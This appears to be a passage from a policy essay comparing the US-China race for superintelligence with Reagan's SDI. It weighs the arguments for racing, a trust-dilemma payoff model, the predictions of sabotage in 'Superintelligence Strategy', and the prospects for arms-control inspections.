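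On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and concerned with internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Within days, Trump had rejected calls for the cooperation that the new dialogue seemed to promise, according to *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026).

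Reagan described the result he wanted from SDI, but Trump has promised to win at AI without defining what winning would be. An official in Beijing therefore cannot tell whether Trump wants the largest share of the market or a weapon that nobody can resist.

### What China did

The table lists China's main policy moves on AI from January 2025, with the event that came just before each one.

| Date | Chinese move | What came before | Most likely main cause |
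|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2025 | State-backed AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan | New American limits on chip exports, four days earlier | Existing industrial policy |
| 25 April 2025 | Xi tells the Politburo that China must master advanced chips and basic software itself | American restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip, made public ten days earlier | Export controls |
| 26 July 2025 | Premier Li Qiang proposes a world AI cooperation organization | American AI Action Plan, three days earlier | Diplomatic aims dating from 2023 |
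| August 2025 | Officials discourage companies from buying the H20 | Washington allows H20 sales again, in July | Support for Chinese chipmakers, perhaps also an American remark |
| 26 August 2025 | "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the economy by 2030 | The premier's use of the same slogan in March 2024 | Domestic aims |
| 9 October 2025 | Export controls on rare-earth metals, with special review of uses in advanced chips and military AI | American extension of its export blacklist to subsidiaries, ten days earlier | Export controls |
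| 23 October 2025 | Party leaders back "extraordinary measures" to develop key technologies, including chips | Approaching end of a five-year plan | Domestic aims and export controls |
| 26 September 2026 | Confirmation of the dialogue and incident channel | Xi's visit to Washington | Diplomacy |

China reacted most clearly to export controls. In April and October 2025, its government acted within ten days of an American restriction, both times with measures on the technology or materials in dispute. It suspended its October controls in November, after Xi and Trump met.

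The American Action Plan is unlikely to have prompted Li Qiang's proposal, even though he made it only three days later. He was speaking at an annual conference, and Sen and Pradhan trace China's attempt to shape global AI rules to an initiative of October 2023. The plan may have affected his wording or the attention he received.

Chinese regulators' advice against buying Nvidia's H20 chip is the best candidate for a reaction to words. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip and wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders found this insulting and that regulators then discouraged purchases. However, the regulators had also questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws, and Chinese chipmakers stood to gain from the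 advice. Lutnick was also talking about a product already on sale rather than a distant goal.

None of the eight moves is clearly a response to American spending. China set up the January fund, worth about $8 billion, four days before Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion private project. The moves listed here include no later Chinese fund of similar size to Stargate.

The table lists only public decisions, so it would miss a secret program, such as a military one. Several causes in the last column are judgments based on timing, and records of internal discussions might show that they are wrong.

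Rendall and colleagues find no obvious public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." They warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

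### The case for racing

In a June 2024 essay, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument for racing to build superintelligence. He predicted that it would give its possessor a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons, and "complete dominance" over countries without it. If so, no government could safely let a rival have it first.

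He also argued that a lead would make AI safer. A country well ahead could slow down at the most dangerous stage to make its systems controllable, while one with a rival close behind would risk being overtaken. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority."

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and would then either accept American terms or be easy to disarm. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would use a lead to improve safety.

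These are arguments for racing, and declaring the race publicly is a separate choice. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be almost impossible to hide, because foreign intelligence could track its energy use, construction, suppliers and staff. If they are right, rivals would learn little from an announcement about what a country is building, but they would learn its purpose, which advocates have already described as military dominance. Amodei also wrote of an "eternal 1991," recalling the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman think such language gives Beijing and Moscow clear reason to worry.

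### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

- A rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack before it was finished.
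- A decisive advantage would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to learn how to control it.
- Whoever controlled a system stronger than foreign armies could also overpower their own country's courts and legislature.

The danger of attack disappears in only three cases. The rival may not understand what is coming, but then there is no race to win. It may not know how far the project has progressed, but that requires secrecy that Katzke and Futerman think is impossible. Or it may expect to win the race itself, but then the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. Espionage does not solve the problem either, since the rival will keep up if it can steal the research and has more reason to attack if it cannot.

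They therefore reject the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. They call it a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0.

The payoffs show how much trust restraint requires. Let *p* be the chance that the other side holds back.

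1. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average.
2. Racing is worth 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*.
3. Holding back is better if 10*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, so *p* must exceed 1/9, or about 11 percent.

That is not much trust, but if a government thinks winning alone is worth 9 instead of 2, *p* must exceed 50 percent. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust is enough. Slogans about winning can therefore do harm by making victory look more valuable and by convincing the other side that restraint is unlikely.

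Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government would race anyway. The government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it otherwise. It considers both outcomes equally bad, so it races. It would not race if an inspection agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 percent, or if the government believed that racing added more than 10 percentage points of risk from war.

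The argument against racing to build superintelligence applies most strongly to people who think it would be decisive. A leader who expects AI to bring large but ordinary advantages can compete hard without contradiction and with less danger. Similarly, the better Americans said the SDI shield would be, the more reason they gave Moscow to fear it and try to stop it.

### Sabotage as the expected reply

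In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that rivals would sabotage any attempt at an AI monopoly. Dan Hendrycks researches AI safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They expect a state to spy first, then secretly corrupt the rival's software or training data. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and finally bomb the data centers.

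"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. No country would try for an AI monopoly, because each would expect the others to disable its project. The paper argues that this describes the present situation and could delay superintelligence without a long treaty negotiation.

On these grounds they oppose the commission's Manhattan Project. Satellites could easily spot a giant government facility in the desert, missiles could destroy it, and many of the best researchers it would need are Chinese citizens. Burying the data centers would take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still get in.

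Hendrycks and colleagues suggest understandings, modeled on the ABM Treaty, that neither country will fortify its data centers, since even a rumor of fortification could alarm the other. In this comparison, a fortified data center is to a rival what Reagan's shield was to Moscow.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that sabotage is as likely as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They also expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Computer attacks might not work. But they think a government might take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

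The Soviet case weakly supports the doubters. There is no known record of Moscow attacking an American laboratory over SDI. But the Soviets had ten or twenty years to find countermeasures, so they may have felt less pressure to act than a government that expected to lose a race within months.

### Leaders' beliefs and the fast follower

In the RAND collection's chapter on preventing attacks, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for war and peace than how close AGI really is. Fear of a first strike can start a war even if the strike is technically impossible. The Soviet case fits this argument, since Gorbachev's advisers gave him a greatly exaggerated picture of SDI.

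But Mueller allows that Chinese leaders might not panic and might choose instead to be a "fast follower," letting Americans pay for the first breakthrough, then copying it and using it better. Attacking American companies would then be counterproductive, and spying would be a priority. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the U.S. government could control an AGI built by a private laboratory.

The moves in the table fit this strategy fairly well. China's AI Plus plan sets targets for using AI, not for inventing AGI. Chinese companies have also shown they can follow quickly. Sen and Pradhan cite a DeepSeek model that cost $5.6 million to train, a small fraction of what they say leading American models cost. But a government interested only in economic growth would have made many of the same moves, so they do not prove that Beijing has chosen to follow.

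Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces. He doubts Washington could enforce such restraint even if it tried, because AI companies and their backers are more vocal and need excitement to attract investment. American officials also oversold SDI, but they worked for the government that was negotiating over it.

Elsewhere in the collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether speed makes matters worse. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when neither side knows how far the other has got, and that a quick and open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is itself the problem because competitors skip safety work. The Soviet record partly supports Kreps, since Moscow became calmer about SDI as its planners learned what the American systems were supposed to do. But SDI also lost political momentum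 during those years, and nobody had to fear losing control of it.

### A Star Wars shield built by AI

Fearon doubts that AGI would let any country escape nuclear retaliation. He considers the objection that AGI might quickly solve missile defense and build the shield Reagan described, and answers first that physics and engineering may not allow one. Nobody could run a full-scale test of a system with thousands of parts, and an attacker could confuse it with decoys or with warheads that change course at random.

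Even a perfect shield would stop only missiles. A rival could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the country, as criminals smuggle huge amounts of drugs, or release them from underwater craft near ports. A critic might insist that AGI would find those too, but Fearon appears to doubt it.

He thinks some limits would apply to any intelligence. If a general picks a plan of attack by flipping coins in private, no computer can predict it. New weapons also need factories, trained people and thousands of decisions about how to use them, so a rival has time to respond. He concludes that getting AGI first would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed one, and that countries therefore have less reason to race.

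This is a good answer to the claim that AI will produce an invincible weapon, but a weaker one to Andropov's 1983 objection, which required only a shield good enough to stop the missiles that survived a first strike. Fearon accepts that AI might somewhat improve the odds of a first strike succeeding. He thinks leaders would be unlikely to plan one but might be tempted in a severe crisis, and he expects the threatened country to spend heavily on countermeasures.

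Fearon argues that nobody can usefully define superintelligence because nobody can imagine it. Rendall and colleagues object more generally that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. The two sides disagree partly about how to plan. Fearon wants to reason from what AI could not do, while Rendall and colleagues think governments should prepare even if the danger is improbable, because the possible loss is so large.

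### How well the comparison with SDI holds

Sen and Pradhan see SDI and Stargate as examples of Washington's habit of answering a rival with a grand technical project that makes the rivalry worse. They say SDI undermined decades of arms control, and they expect Stargate to strengthen Chinese competition. They also cite Elon Musk's claim that Stargate's investors lacked the money.

Stargate is an awkward match for SDI because OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle were to build it with private money. They planned to invest an initial $100 billion, more than Congress gave SDI in nine years, even after adjusting for inflation. Data centers also have customers, so the companies had a reason to build them whether or not the president wanted to beat China.

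Reagan's speech described defenses far beyond the technology of the time, but AI was already advancing quickly before governments began declaring races. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, investment in training AI had doubled every year for nearly a decade by 2025. AI now does much of the programming needed to build new AI. Soviet physicists could only guess at what an American laser might become, but Chinese engineers can study published research, test models and compare them with their own. If the Chinese government responds to AI, it may therefore be reacting to existing products rather than to speeches.

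The closer parallel is the claim that AI will soon yield a decisive weapon. Like Reagan's claim, it still depends on forecasts, and the people making it often want money or looser rules. It is harder to check than Reagan's in one respect, because the American Physical Society could state how far each kind of laser fell short of what missile defense needed, while there is no agreed measure of how far today's AI is from a system that could defeat a nuclear power.

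Private ownership also changes what a rival can bargain for. Gorbachev could ask Reagan to keep SDI in the laboratory because Reagan controlled the program. An American president could regulate AI companies, but that would mean restricting a large industry with millions of users. A company's promise to Beijing would be even less useful, since its competitors would not be bound by it.

Moscow could oppose SDI as a whole because it had one main purpose and offered nothing the Soviet Union wanted. China wants AI for its factories, hospitals and offices, so it has no interest in a general ban. Its civilian industry also supplies much of what it would need to copy an American military program. An outsider would therefore struggle to distinguish a Chinese response from ordinary economic policy.

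There is also no AI equivalent of the ABM Treaty, which gave Soviet diplomats an agreed rule to defend. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection, doubt that a traditional treaty is possible. Military and civilian AI look almost identical, so inspectors would have to examine software and data that both countries consider secret. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies instead agree to make military AI recognizable, for example by running it on separate hardware.

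Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they think a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and be separate from the ordinary economy. Whether they are right depends on who builds it. Inspectors could watch for a government project of the kind the commission proposed, but would have more trouble if a company reached superintelligence by improving a product it already sold.

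Without inspections, each government has to decide whether to believe the other's assurances. Mueller expects rivals to believe actions over words when the two conflict, and warns that even real restraint may not improve a bad reputation much. Washington restricts sales of the chips needed to build superintelligence, so Beijing has the same reason to doubt an American promise to share the benefits that Gorbachev had to doubt Reagan's offer to share SDI. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened those restrictions, which they take as a sign that it is not consistently racing.

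China called its new dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The incident channel may be more useful than further assurances, because either government can use it to explain an accident without first convincing the other that its long-term aims are peaceful.
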